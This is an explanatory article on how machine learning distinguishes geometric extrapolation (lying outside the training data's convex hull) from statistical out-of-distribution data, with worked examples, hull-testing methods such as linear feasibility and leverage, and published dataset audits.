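# Extrapolation and out-of-distribution data in machine learning: the geometric and the statistical definitions

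## What do "extrapolation" and "out-of-distribution" mean?

A machine learning model learns from examples and then makes predictions about new inputs. When a new input differs from the examples in a way that might make the prediction less accurate, people usually say either that the model has to extrapolate or that the input is out-of-distribution (OOD). Many writers treat the terms as synonyms, but their mathematical definitions differ. Extrapolation is a geometric idea about where a point lies relative to a finite set of other points, while out-of-distribution is a statistical idea about the process that produced the data. An input can meet either definition without meeting the other, so a test for one condition can miss the other.

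### Basic vocabulary

The training set is the list of inputs, each with its label, that an algorithm used to fit the model. An input is a row of numbers, one per feature, such as a patient's age and weight or the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Each input is therefore a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The label is the answer the model should learn to give, such as a diagnosis or a price.

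Statisticians usually assume that a random process with fixed probabilities generated the training set. Those probabilities are the training distribution. Nobody observes it directly, and the training set is only evidence about it, just as a hundred rolls of a die are only evidence about the probability of each face.

Density is probability per unit of volume at a point, so it is high where data are concentrated and low where they are sparse. Its value depends on the units. For example, if the density of adult heights near 170 centimetres is 0.04 per centimetre, the same density is 4 per metre.

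The support of a distribution is the smallest closed region (one that includes its own edges) that contains all the probability. For a die roll, the support is the numbers one to six. *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* (2023) defines support as the set where the density is positive. For most ordinary examples, the two definitions differ only at the edges. The closed-region definition also works for data on a thin curve, where density per unit of area does not exist.

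The convex hull of the training points x₁, …, xₙ is the set of all their weighted averages w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. For numbers on a line, the hull is the range from the smallest to the largest. On a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. For example, the hull of (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) contains (1, 1), which equals half of the first point plus a quarter of each of the others. It does not contain (3, 3), because the coordinates of any weighted average of the three points add up to at most 4.

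### The two definitions

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, give the usual geometric definition. A new point counts as interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the dataset or on its boundary, and as extrapolation otherwise. The definition depends on the point, a finite dataset and a choice of coordinates, but not on probability. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) adopts the same definition but finds its binary answer too coarse for judging whether to trust a prediction, since one made close to the hull may still be reliable. Adding a training point can enlarge the hull and turn an extrapolation into an interpolation, but never the reverse.

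Some authors use a different hull. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) counts a point as extrapolation only if at least one of its features falls outside the range that feature had in training. By this rule, the point (3, 3) in the example above is an interpolation, since both coordinates lie between 0 and 4.

The statistical definition compares two distributions. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) describes a setting as out-of-distribution when the test data has a different distribution from the training data. Two distributions differ if they assign different probabilities to at least one region. *Explanation Shift* (2023) calls a new dataset out-of-distribution if its inputs come from a different distribution than the training inputs.

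A single input is OOD only if it came from a different process than the one that produced the training set, so one of two identical inputs can be OOD while the other is not. For example, if a hospital's old and new scanners produce the same image, pixel for pixel, but only the old scanner supplied training data, then the new scanner's image is OOD, even though no one could distinguish it from the old scanner's by inspecting it. People often use the term more loosely, calling an input OOD merely because it looks unusual.

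### Four combinations, and a fifth case

The two definitions can be combined in four ways. The last row of the table adds a case where the distribution changes but the new points stay where the training points were.

| Example | Inside the convex hull? | Inside the support? | From the training distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw in the middle of a cloud | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Centre of a ring of data | Yes | No | No |
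| Fresh draw beyond the sample's range | No | Yes | Yes |
| Remote point from another source | No | No | No |
| Same support, different weights | Usually yes | Yes | No |

The easy case is a new point in the middle of the existing data. Suppose a clinic has recorded the ages and weights of a thousand adults, and the next patient is 45 years old and weighs 75 kilograms. The data points of many earlier patients surround this one, and the new patient came to the clinic through the same process as they did. So a prediction for this patient is an interpolation on in-distribution data.

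A point can lie inside the convex hull of the training data and still be out-of-support. Suppose that a model predicts the speed of vehicles on a ring road from their position on a map, and that the road is a circle of radius 10 kilometres around a city centre. All the training points lie on the circle. Their convex hull is a many-sided polygon that fills most of the disc, and the city centre lies well inside it, so a prediction for the centre is an interpolation. The centre is nevertheless out-of-support, because no vehicle on the ring road can be there, and the nearest training point is 10 kilometres away.

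The centre lies outside the hull only if all the training vehicles are on one half of the road. If n vehicles take independent positions and every position is equally likely, the probability of this is n/2ⁿ⁻¹. For any given vehicle, the chance that all the others lie within the half circle clockwise from it is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, and at most one vehicle can have that property, so the n chances add up. With four vehicles, the centre lies outside the hull half of the time, and with twenty, about once in 26,000 datasets. The centre is out-of-support in every dataset, whether or not it lies inside the hull.

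This matters because data carry no information about labels outside the support. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) states formally that the training distribution fixes the relation between inputs and labels only where it puts probability, and leaves it arbitrary elsewhere. For example, two cities could produce identical data from their ring roads even if central traffic moves at 20 kilometres an hour in one and 60 in the other. No amount of ring-road data would distinguish them without an assumption about how speeds vary across a city.

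A milder version of the problem arises where the support has no hole but training points are sparse in some regions. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) observes that a model may predict better just outside the hull, close to known points, than in a sparse region inside it. It also maintains that prediction is generally harder outside the hull in most practical scenarios, so the geometric rule of thumb still generally holds, with exceptions.

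### A fresh draw can fall outside the hull

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) uses a circle to illustrate that extrapolation can also occur when training and test data share one distribution. On the ring road, a new vehicle drawn from the training distribution lies outside the polygon formed by the earlier vehicles unless it sits at exactly the same position as one of them. If the road is an ideal circle, every new position that the distribution can produce is therefore an extrapolation, and every interpolation other than the training points themselves is out-of-support.

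One-dimensional data show the same effect more weakly, and a short argument gives its size. Suppose we draw n numbers independently from one continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero. We want the probability that the next number drawn falls outside the range of the first n.

The argument rests on exchangeability. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, a list of random values is exchangeable if every reordering of the list has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition, because their order carries no information. Now sort all n + 1 values from smallest to largest. By exchangeability, the last value to arrive is as likely to take any one position in the sorted list as any other. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of methods that build prediction intervals on this principle, states the result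 as a rank that is uniform over the numbers 1 to n + 1. The new value falls below all the earlier ones if its rank is 1 and above all of them if its rank is n + 1. Each event has probability 1/(n + 1), so the chance that the new value lies outside the range is

2/(n + 1).

This is 20% for n = 9, 2% for n = 99, and 0.2% for n = 999. The figure doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, so it is the same for a bell curve and for incomes with a long upper tail. But it is an average over possible training sets as well as over new draws. If a particular sample of 99 covers an unusually narrow range, the next draw is more likely to fall outside it. With a training set of 99 and 1,000 new draws, one should expect about 20 extrapolations even if the distribution hasn't changed.

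The result is the one-dimensional case of an identity that the statistician Bradley Efron proved in 1965. The chance that a new point falls outside the hull of n earlier ones equals the expected number of corners of the hull of n + 1 points, divided by n + 1. Buchta (2021), in *The Duality of the Volumes and the Numbers of Vertices*, gives this identity for points drawn uniformly from a convex region, and Last and Molchanov (2026), in *Efron type identities for stopping sets and Poisson hulls*, describe it more generally for independent points from a common probability distribution. *Adaptive estimation of convex and polytopal support* (2013) gives a short proof by leaving out one point at a time. With probability one, a point lies outside the hull of the others exactly when it is a corner of the hull of the whole set. Each of the n + 1 points is equally likely to be a corner, which gives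 the ratio.

On a line, the hull has two corners, the smallest and largest values, so the identity gives a chance of 2/(n + 1) that a new point falls outside the hull. On the circle, every point is a corner, so the chance is one. The chance also comes close to one in ordinary data with many features, as Balestriero and colleagues argue.

The ring road can give either result, depending on how the dataset records the vehicles' positions. In map coordinates, the next vehicle falls outside the hull with probability 100%. If the dataset instead records each position as a single number, the distance along the road from a fixed starting point, then with 99 training vehicles the probability is 2%. The vehicles and the process behind them are the same in both cases.

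### A remote point, and the role of assumptions

A point can also be both an extrapolation and OOD. For example, a training set might contain adult heights between 150 and 200 centimetres, and a clerk might enter a new height in millimetres, as 1,720. This value is an extrapolation because it lies far outside the hull of the training data, and it is OOD because it comes from a data-entry mistake that played no part in producing that data.

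Whether 1,720 centimetres is also out-of-support depends on what one assumes about the training distribution. Human height has a physical limit, so 1,720 centimetres lies outside any realistic support. But the normal distribution (the bell curve that statisticians often use for heights) has positive density at every number, so under that model nothing is out-of-support, and 1,720 just has a very small density. The convex hull requires no such assumption because it depends only on the numbers in the file.

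### Shift without extrapolation

A distribution can also change while new points stay within the range of the training data. Suppose a model predicts blood pressure for patients aged 20 to 80. In the training data, 90% of patients are under 50, but at the clinic where the model is used, 90% are over 50. Both distributions have the same support, and with a few thousand training patients, hardly any new age lies outside the recorded range. The average error still changes, because the proportions of younger and older patients have changed. If the model is wrong by 4 units on average for younger patients and by 10 for older ones, its overall average error rises from 4.6 to 9.4, even though its average error within each group stays the same.

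Researchers call a change of this sort covariate shift. The distribution of the inputs changes, while the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed. In label shift, as *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* defines it, the distribution of labels changes, while the distribution of inputs for each label stays fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* uses the term concept shift for a change in the relation between inputs and labels. For example, if doctors lower the threshold for diagnosing high blood pressure, the same patient with the same readings can get a different label. The distribution of the inputs can stay the same, so neither a geometric nor a statistical test of the inputs would detect the change.

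### In-support, out-of-support and out-of-combination data

Because "out-of-distribution" covers everything from a small change in how common each kind of input is to a wholly new kind of input, several authors divide it further. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) begins with shifts in which the density ratio, the test density divided by the training density at the same point, is bounded. In the blood-pressure example, if ages are spread evenly within each half of the range, the ratio is 9 for older patients and 1/9 for younger ones, so it is bounded by 9. Shifts with a bounded ratio allow rigorous guarantees about error.

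The ratio of test density to training density can be unbounded even when the two distributions have the same support. Suppose the training data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the test data follow one centred on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. Both distributions have the whole real line as support, but the ratio at a point x is e^(x − ½), which is about 12 at x = 3, about 90 at x = 5, and grows without limit. Shifts of this kind fall between bounded shifts and truly novel inputs, because the test data lie where training data are possible but concentrate where they are extremely rare.

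Netanyahu and colleagues call data out-of-support when some region has positive probability under the test distribution and zero probability under the training distribution. They reserve the word "extrapolation" for this condition. They would call a prediction at the centre of the ring road an extrapolation, whereas Balestriero and colleagues would call it an interpolation, so readers have to check which definition a paper uses.

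Out-of-combination data are a special case of out-of-support data in which an input has two parts, and the training distribution can produce each part but not the pair. For example, if the training distribution produces only red squares, blue squares and blue circles, it covers both colours and both shapes, but a red circle is out-of-combination. Netanyahu and colleagues single out this case because, under additional assumptions about structure, the familiar parts can determine the answer for the new pair.

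The centre of the ring road is also an out-of-combination point. Vehicles at the northernmost and southernmost points of the road share its east–west coordinate, and others share its north–south coordinate, but no vehicle has both. This point lies inside the convex hull, but out-of-combination points can also lie outside it. For example, if training points fill small patches around (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), a point at (4, 4) is out-of-combination and well outside the hull.

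With real data, nobody knows the support, so any division of examples into those inside and outside it is an estimate. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) estimated this division for three test sets that differ from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For ImageNet-V2, a later set of photographs in the same categories, it placed 1,920 images in support and 8,080 outside. For a set of sketches, it placed 162 in support and 50,727 outside, and for ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects, it placed 588 in support and 29,412 outside.

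The counts for the sketches and renditions match what a viewer sees, since the few images in the in-support groups look more like photographs. ImageNet-V2 is harder to interpret because, according to the paper, images in its two groups are difficult to tell apart by eye. The method may have detected a real difference that people overlook, or it may have drawn the border in the wrong place, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

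### How the terms acquired their present meanings

The terms "interpolation" and "extrapolation" are much older than machine learning, and one of their technical uses comes from the study of time series. *Interpolation und Extrapolation von stationären zufälligen Folgen*, by the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov (Kolmogoroff, 1941, in the German spelling), dealt with stationary random sequences, whose statistical properties stay the same over time. RAND, the American research organisation, describes an English work of the same title as being about the conditions under which one can extrapolate or interpolate such sequences to any given accuracy from enough terms. Balestriero and colleagues consider the origin of the two notions hard to trace, but they cite Kolmogorov's work and a 1949 book by Norbert Wiener for definitions of both. Extrapolating meant predicting the future of the process from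 its past and present, while interpolating meant estimating a value at a time between observations.

The convex hull extends this idea from times to points with many features. For a set of observation times, the hull is the interval from the first to the last, and the future lies outside it. If the process is stationary, tomorrow's value has the same distribution as yesterday's, so a forecast extrapolates in time without any change of distribution.

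Machine learning researchers used "extrapolation" in the convex-hull sense for years before many of them wrote down a definition. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* noted in 2019 that the field often used the word but rarely defined it. A year later, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* gave the convex-hull definition. It reported finding no earlier definition in the machine learning literature, but acknowledged works that used the term in this sense and others that used it for any kind of strong generalisation.

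"Interpolation" also has a second technical meaning. A model is in the "interpolation regime" when it has zero training loss, meaning it reproduces every training label exactly. This describes how well the model fits its training data, not where a new input lies. Balestriero and colleagues warn against confusing the two meanings, as does *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021), which points out that the training set has a convex hull whether or not the model fits it perfectly. A network with zero training loss therefore extrapolates on any input outside that hull, while a straight line that misses every training label still interpolates at any input between the smallest and largest training inputs.

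## How is a point tested for lying outside the training data?

With a single feature, a new point lies outside the training data if it is below the smallest training value or above the largest. In general, a point lies outside if no weighted average of the training points equals it. Checking each feature against its own range isn't enough when there are several, because the convex hull also depends on which values occurred together.

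### Finding the weights

For a new point z and training points x₁, …, xₙ, the weights must satisfy

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ = z,  w₁ + … + wₙ = 1,  and every wᵢ ≥ 0.

The weights are the unknowns. With k features, the first condition gives k equations, one per feature, and the second gives one more. Finding non-negative weights that satisfy these linear equations is a linear feasibility problem, which standard linear programming software can solve. The political scientists King and Zeng (2006) put the test in this form in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*. Their version has nothing to maximise or minimise, so the software can stop once it finds any valid weights or establishes that none exist.

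For a triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), the weights that reproduce a point (a, b) are a/4 on (4, 0), b/4 on (0, 4) and 1 − a/4 − b/4 on (0, 0). For (1, 1), the weights are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, so the point is inside the triangle. For (3, 3), they are 3/4, 3/4 and −1/2, and the negative weight means the point is outside. With more than three training points on a plane, many sets of weights usually reproduce the new point, and it is inside if at least one set has no negative weights.

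A more obvious method is to compute the boundary of the hull and check which side the point is on. This works with two features but not with many, because the number of facets (the hull's flat faces) grows too fast. King and Zeng put the number on the order of n^(k/2) for n points and k features. For 1,000 points and 20 features, that is 10³⁰ facets, while the feasibility problem has 1,000 unknowns and 21 equations. King and Zeng found few attempts to compute hulls with more than eight or nine variables, and report that their own method finishes in seconds even with very many. They later learned that a little-known 1986 note by Kallay had offered a related solution.

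The check has one unknown for every training point and needs a separate solution for each new point, so the computation required is not always negligible. *Should Machine Learning Models Report to Us When They Are Clueless?* (2022) calls it negligible, which is plausible for one patient and a few thousand training records.

If no valid weights exist, some hyperplane separates the new point from all the training points. A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and the equivalent flat surface in higher dimensions. For (3, 3), one such line is x + y = 5, because x + y is at most 4 in the triangle and 6 at (3, 3). Farkas' lemma guarantees that either valid weights or a separating hyperplane exists, but never both, so whichever is found proves the answer and can be checked with simple arithmetic.

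Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022), in *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, project a point z onto the hull to measure how far outside it lies, which the yes-or-no answer doesn't show. They keep the same conditions on the weights but look for the weighted average closest to z, a constrained least squares problem. If the smallest distance is zero, the point is in the hull. For (3, 3), the closest point is (2, 2), an equal mixture of (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the distance is √2, or about 1.41. The arrow from (2, 2) to (3, 3) gives the direction of extrapolation, and the separating line is perpendicular to it.

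### Hidden extrapolation, boxes and ellipsoids

The point (3, 3) is an example of what regression textbooks call hidden extrapolation, where each coordinate is within the range of the training data but the combination lies outside the data. *Outliers and Influential Observations*, a chapter of an online statistics course, illustrates this with body measurements. In its data, triceps measurements run from about 14 to 32 and thigh measurements from about 42 to 58.5, but nobody has a triceps value of 16 and a thigh value of 55, because people with small triceps values tend to have small thighs.

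Testing for extrapolation is especially important when someone uses a model to search for the best settings of a process, because the most extreme predictions often lie where there are no data to constrain them. In *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022) found in simulations and real examples that an unconstrained search frequently selects settings that are extrapolations.

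The simplest check, known as the bounding box, is whether each of the point's features falls within that feature's range in the training data. Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, discuss this check for models that predict the properties of chemicals from their structure. They note that it doesn't account for correlations between features and can't detect empty regions inside the box. Rotating the box to align with the directions of greatest variation in the data accounts for correlations but still doesn't detect empty regions. In the triangle example, (3, 3) correctly falls outside the rotated box, but (−1, 1) falls inside it, even though no training point has a negative coordinate.

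Linear regression has another check, called leverage. The leverage of a new point z is

h(z) = zᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹z,

where X has one row per training input, and z and every row of X begin with a 1 if the model has an intercept. The variance of the model's fitted value at z is h(z) times the variance of the noise in the labels, so high leverage means that the data determine the prediction poorly. With one feature, the formula becomes 1/n + (z − x̄)²/Σ(xⱼ − x̄)², which grows with the squared distance from the mean x̄. With several features, the points whose leverage is below a given limit form an ellipsoid, elongated in the directions in which the data vary most.

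The usual limit is the highest leverage of any training point. In the body-fat example, a triceps value of 14 with a mid-arm value of 30 has a leverage of 0.504, which is above that limit and is called hidden extrapolation in the course. Values of 19.5 and 29 have a leverage of 0.175, and about 11% of the training points have a higher one.

This limit goes back to the statistician R. Dennis Cook, whose work Conn, Johnson and Boveng (2015) extend in *On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data When Making Statistical Predictions*. By their account, Cook defined the independent variable hull as the smallest convex set that contains all the inputs of a linear regression. They count a new point as inside this hull if its leverage is no higher than the training maximum, but such a point can lie outside it. The points within the leverage limit form an ellipsoid, which contains the whole hull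 because it is convex and contains all the training points, but it also extends beyond the hull. Lecture notes from Dalhousie University give the valid form of the rule, that leverage above the training maximum implies extrapolation.

In the triangle, a point's leverage is the sum of its squared weights, and each corner has a leverage of 1. The table compares the three checks.

| Point | Bounding box | Convex hull | Leverage (limit 1) |
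|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Inside | Inside | 0.38, inside |
| (2.5, 2.5) | Inside | Outside | 0.84, inside |
| (3, 3) | Inside | Outside | 1.38, outside |
| (2, −0.5) | Outside | Outside | 0.66, inside |

The box and the ellipsoid both miss some extrapolations, and neither contains the other. But if the ellipsoid's leverage limit is the highest leverage in the training data, neither test rejects a point inside the hull.

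Many users choose a limit other than the highest leverage in the training set. JMP's *Statistical Details for Extrapolation Control Metrics* (2025), part of the manual for a statistics program, offers both that maximum and a multiple of the average leverage, p/n, where p is the number of variables and n the number of observations. The default multiple is three. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, a toxicology study of fluorinated chemicals, combines a bounding box with a limit of 3(p + 1)/n. A limit based on the average can be lower than the leverage of some training points, in which case the check rejects those points. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models to Predict Thyroid Hormone* disruption reports that no method of setting a model's limits is universally accepted in that field, and that about 37% of the models it covered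 had no explicit limits.

Leverage has an advantage over the hull because it takes account of the model's form. If a regression includes squared terms, the rows of X contain the squares, and Conn and colleagues show that the accepted region can then have a hole in the middle of the data. They extend the idea to other kinds of model by replacing leverage with the variance of the prediction, and accept a location if its variance is no higher than the maximum at the surveyed locations. In their example, a simulated animal survey, the model overestimated the number of animals by 57% across the whole area, but by only 16% within the accepted part. With real counts of ribbon seals in the Bering Sea, two of their three models predicted implausibly many seals along the southern edge of the study area, and most of that region fell outside the limit.

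*Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data* explains that a variance check can also miss extrapolation. If a model predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, that probability approaches 0 or 1 at extreme inputs, and the variance of the outcome shrinks towards zero. An input far from all the data can then pass the check because its variance is so low.

### Extreme counterfactuals

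King and Zeng wanted a test for "what if" questions in political science, where a model that fits the data well can still give answers that depend mostly on its assumptions. For example, a model fitted to data on US presidents might show how approval would change if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same model also gives an answer for a rise of 200 points, but its confidence interval is valid only if the model still holds there.

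Suppose two models agree at the centre of the data and their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂. At distance d from the centre, each prediction has changed by at most its slope limit times d, so the predictions differ by at most (L₁ + L₂)d. With slope limits of 2 and 3, the models can differ by up to 5 at distance 1 and up to 50 at distance 10. This is only an upper limit, so two models may still agree far from the data. The bound depends on distance from the centre, not from the edge of the hull, so it doesn't show that anything changes abruptly at the edge.

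King and Zeng then applied the hull test to a large dataset on democracy and state failure. For each country in each year, they changed the form of government, left the other variables alone, and checked whether the resulting point was still in the hull. Poland as an autocracy in 1990 was inside, but Canada as an autocracy and Saudi Arabia as a full democracy, both in 1996, were outside. Of 5,814 such changes between autocracy and full democracy, 28.4% stayed in the hull. The share was 53.1% for democracies turned into autocracies and 17.6% for autocracies turned into democracies.

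King and Zeng conclude that most estimates of this kind rest more on modelling assumptions than on evidence. The test results show that the data contain few comparable cases, but they can't show that the estimates are wrong, since nobody has observed Canada as an autocracy. The test is also less informative when there are good independent reasons to trust a formula beyond the data. In *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a reply to critics, King and Zeng defend their checks for the more common case in which researchers are unsure of the right formula.

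They considered testing whether a point lies in the support instead, but judged the support too hard to estimate with more than a few variables. They recommend a second measure, based on Gower distance, to catch gaps inside the hull. Gower distance divides the difference in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. If few training points are within a distance of about 0.1 of a new point, they suggest treating it as off the support even if it is in the hull. The nearest possible vehicle to the centre of the ring road is at a distance of 0.25. *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) suggests defining extrapolation itself as prediction where training points are sparse.

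### What a deterministic test depends on

The hull test involves no probability, so it needs no density estimate and no threshold, apart from a small tolerance for rounding errors. Two people with the same file will get the same answer, but the answer can change if they clean the data differently or record the features in another way.

A single outlier can greatly enlarge the hull. Adding the point (10, 10) to the triangle makes (3, 3) an interpolation, with a weight of 0.3 on the new point and 0.7 on (0, 0). This would be true even if the original triangle held a million points and (10, 10) were a typing error. King and Zeng therefore assume that the analyst has removed outliers first. They point out that outliers can only hide extrapolations, so finding a point outside the hull despite them is even more reliable.

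When there are more features than training points, the hull is flat, like a triangle in three-dimensional space, so a new point almost never lies in it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* calls computing the hull useless in that case.

Categorical variables are another difficulty, because the convex hull contains mixtures that don't exist. Yousefzadeh and Cao give the example of a person who is 20% nurse, 50% farmer and 30% programmer. The size of the problem depends on how the categories are coded. If nurses are coded as 1, farmers as 2 and programmers as 3, a farmer is halfway between a nurse and a programmer, and can count as an interpolation even if the training set contains no farmers.

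Giving each occupation its own yes-or-no column prevents this error. A weighted average can equal 1 in the farmer column only if every point with a positive weight is a farmer, so a real farmer is in the hull only if other farmers can reproduce the rest of the record. But the nearest hull point to someone outside the hull can still mix occupations. Yousefzadeh and Cao can rule this out by requiring each of these columns to be 0 or 1, but that makes the problem non-convex, so finding the nearest point efficiently is no longer guaranteed.

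Text has a convex hull only after a function called an embedding converts it to numbers, and the choice of embedding can change whether a given text lies inside the hull. For example, an embedding that only counts words gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same coordinates, so if one sentence is in the training set, the other is in the hull. An embedding that takes account of word order gives them different coordinates, so the sentence that isn't in the training set may lie outside the hull.

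Some changes of coordinates can't affect the answer. An invertible affine change replaces every point x by Ax + b, where A is an invertible matrix and b a fixed shift. Changes of units and rotations are examples. If z = Σwᵢxᵢ and the weights sum to one, then

Az + b = Σwᵢ(Axᵢ) + bΣwᵢ = Σwᵢ(Axᵢ + b).

So the same weights reproduce the new point from the new training points, and a point inside the hull stays inside. Because the change is invertible, the same argument in reverse shows that it cannot move an outside point into the hull.

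The distance and direction of extrapolation can change, though. Suppose the triangle's second feature is measured in units ten times smaller, so that (3, 3) becomes (3, 30) and (0, 4) becomes (0, 40). The nearest point in the hull is then about (1.02, 29.8), or (1.02, 2.98) in the old units, instead of (2, 2). Both features contributed equally to the extrapolation before the change, but now nearly all of it seems to be in the first.

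Nonlinear changes to the features can change whether a point is inside the hull. Suppose three training households have an income and savings, in thousands, of (1, 100), (100, 1) and (100, 100). A new household at (20, 20) is outside their hull, because its two amounts add up to 40 and those of every training household add up to at least 101. If an analyst takes base-10 logarithms, as is common with money, the training points become (0, 2), (2, 0) and (2, 2), and the new household, at about (1.3, 1.3), is inside. The centre of the ring road is inside the hull in map coordinates but outside it in polar coordinates, where its radius is 0 and every training vehicle has a radius of 10. Replacing a date with periodic (Fourier) features can also bring a future date within the range of the training data.

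Adding features can move a point out of the hull but never into it, because any weights that reproduce the longer list of features also reproduce the shorter one. For example, with training values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, a new value of 2.5 is an interpolation. If the analyst adds the square as a second feature, the new point becomes (2.5, 6.25). This is an extrapolation, because the point lies just below the line from (2, 4) to (3, 9), which is part of the hull's lower edge. King and Zeng recommend adding squares only if they belong in the true relationship, because otherwise the test can wrongly classify a point as an extrapolation.

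### An audit of three datasets

Yousefzadeh and Cao used the projection method to audit three datasets and found extrapolation in all of them. The Adult dataset, used to predict income from US census records, has 32,561 training samples and 16,281 test samples. Of the test samples, 52% were considerably outside the hull. This included 7% for which no training sample had the same gender, race, native country, marital status and work class. The other 45% could reach the hull through changes in numerical features alone, which on average meant changing years of education by 29% and weekly working hours by 27%.

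Anong, one of their examples, is a 55-year-old unmarried Thai woman in a managerial job. When they let the search change her type of work, the nearest point was a 26-year-old single Thai woman in a clerical job. When they also stopped requiring a match on nationality and gender, the nearest point was a mixture of people with an average age of 42. The direction of extrapolation therefore depends on which features the auditor allows to change.

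The second dataset, from the credit-scoring company FICO, has 23 features about people's credit histories and no demographic information. In this dataset, 54% of the test samples were outside the hull. For one typical sample, the audit lists an "installment burden" of −8 and a value of 12 at the nearest point in the hull. But −8 is the dataset's code for missing information, so this feature's contribution to the distance is meaningless.

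The third dataset has 1,048,575 health records from US veterans with HIV, also with 23 features. Yousefzadeh and Cao used 838,860 records for training and 209,715 for testing, and about 15% of the test records were considerably outside the hull. The average distance was about 175, which depends heavily on the units used. They report a distance of 189 for a patient they call Bob. Calculating the distance from the listed differences gives the same number only if every feature stays in its original units. Bob's platelet count accounts for about 42% of the squared distance. His creatinine level, a sign of kidney disease, is ten times that of the nearest point but accounts for less than 1% because creatinine values are small numbers in these units.

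Yousefzadeh and Cao propose that AI systems automatically report when they extrapolate, by how much and in which features, and that human experts review cases of excessive extrapolation. They don't set a threshold for "excessive", and if experts reviewed every point outside the convex hull of the training data, they would have to review more than half of the people in the Adult and FICO test sets. The reports could also raise privacy problems, since the nearest point in the hull may reveal other patients' records. For patients, Yousefzadeh and Cao suggest naming only the features involved.

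They also state that being outside the hull doesn't make an input OOD. For example, Yousefzadeh and Cao split a single dataset of veterans' records into training and test sets, so the roughly 31,000 test records outside the hull came from the same source as the records inside it.

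## How often do ordinary test points lie outside the convex hull, and does it predict errors?

With one feature, a fresh draw from the training distribution falls outside the range of n training values with probability 2/(n + 1), which is small for a large dataset. With hundreds of features, as in images, nearly every fresh draw falls outside the convex hull of the training data. Balestriero and colleagues argue from this that interpolation almost never happens in any dataset with more than 100 dimensions, given the amount of data that computers can realistically handle, so the models in use must be extrapolating. Some of these models outperform humans, so the researchers conclude that extrapolation isn't necessarily something to avoid, and that hull membership is a poor guide to how well a model generalises (predicts correctly on new inputs).

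The geometric part of this argument is well supported, and for standard distributions the case is stronger than the paper suggests. The claim about errors needs separate evidence, because a model that does well outside the hull could still do better inside it.

### Which dimension matters

Balestriero and colleagues distinguish three meanings of a dataset's dimension. The ambient dimension is the number of features. The intrinsic dimension is the minimum number of variables needed to describe the data. The convex hull dimension, written d\*, is the dimension of the smallest affine subspace that contains all the data (a line, a plane, or their higher-dimensional equivalent). For example, a ring road has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because distance along the road is enough to locate a vehicle, but its d\* is 2, because no straight line contains the road. If the road is level and the dataset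 also records altitude, the ambient dimension is 3, but the other two stay the same.

They ran three simulations to test which of these numbers controls the chance that a new point lies in the hull, with 500,000 trials for each estimate. In one, every feature independently followed a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 (a standard Gaussian distribution), and the training set size needed for a given chance of interpolation grew exponentially with the number of features. In another, the data lay on a one-dimensional curve that wound through more and more dimensions. The required size again grew exponentially, even though the intrinsic dimension was always 1. The remaining simulation placed four-dimensional Gaussian data in spaces of higher ambient dimension, and the extra dimensions did not change the required size.

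In a blog post that borrows the paper's title, Laura Ruis repeated the simulations and published the code. She reads the original figure as showing that a Gaussian training set needs about 10 points for a 50% chance of interpolation in two dimensions and about 250 in seven. Her version of the curve experiment was noisier because it used only 100 trials per estimate, but it showed the same pattern.

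These results show that a low intrinsic dimension doesn't guarantee interpolation. The probability of interpolation depends on the shape of the data as well as on d\*. In two dimensions, ten Gaussian points give an even chance of interpolation, but on an ideal ring road the chance is zero for any number of vehicles.

### Images and embeddings

Balestriero and colleagues then tested three collections of real images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small colour photographs) and ImageNet. They reduced each image to at most 147 dimensions, either by cropping it to a central patch or by smoothing and shrinking the whole image. In all three, the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of dimensions rose, and it became negligible at far fewer dimensions than the full image has.

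If a test patch lies outside the hull of the training patches, the full test image must also lie outside the hull of the full training images, because adding features can never bring a point into the hull.

The share fell at a different rate in each collection. Balestriero and colleagues attribute this to differences in d\*, which they estimated by counting how many directions account for 90% to 99% of the variance. This explanation is doubtful, because every direction counts equally in an exact hull test, however little the data vary along it, unless the variance is exactly zero. Dividing one feature by a thousand, for example, doesn't change which points are in the hull. Differences in the shape of the distributions, or rounding tolerances in the test, probably explain part of the pattern.

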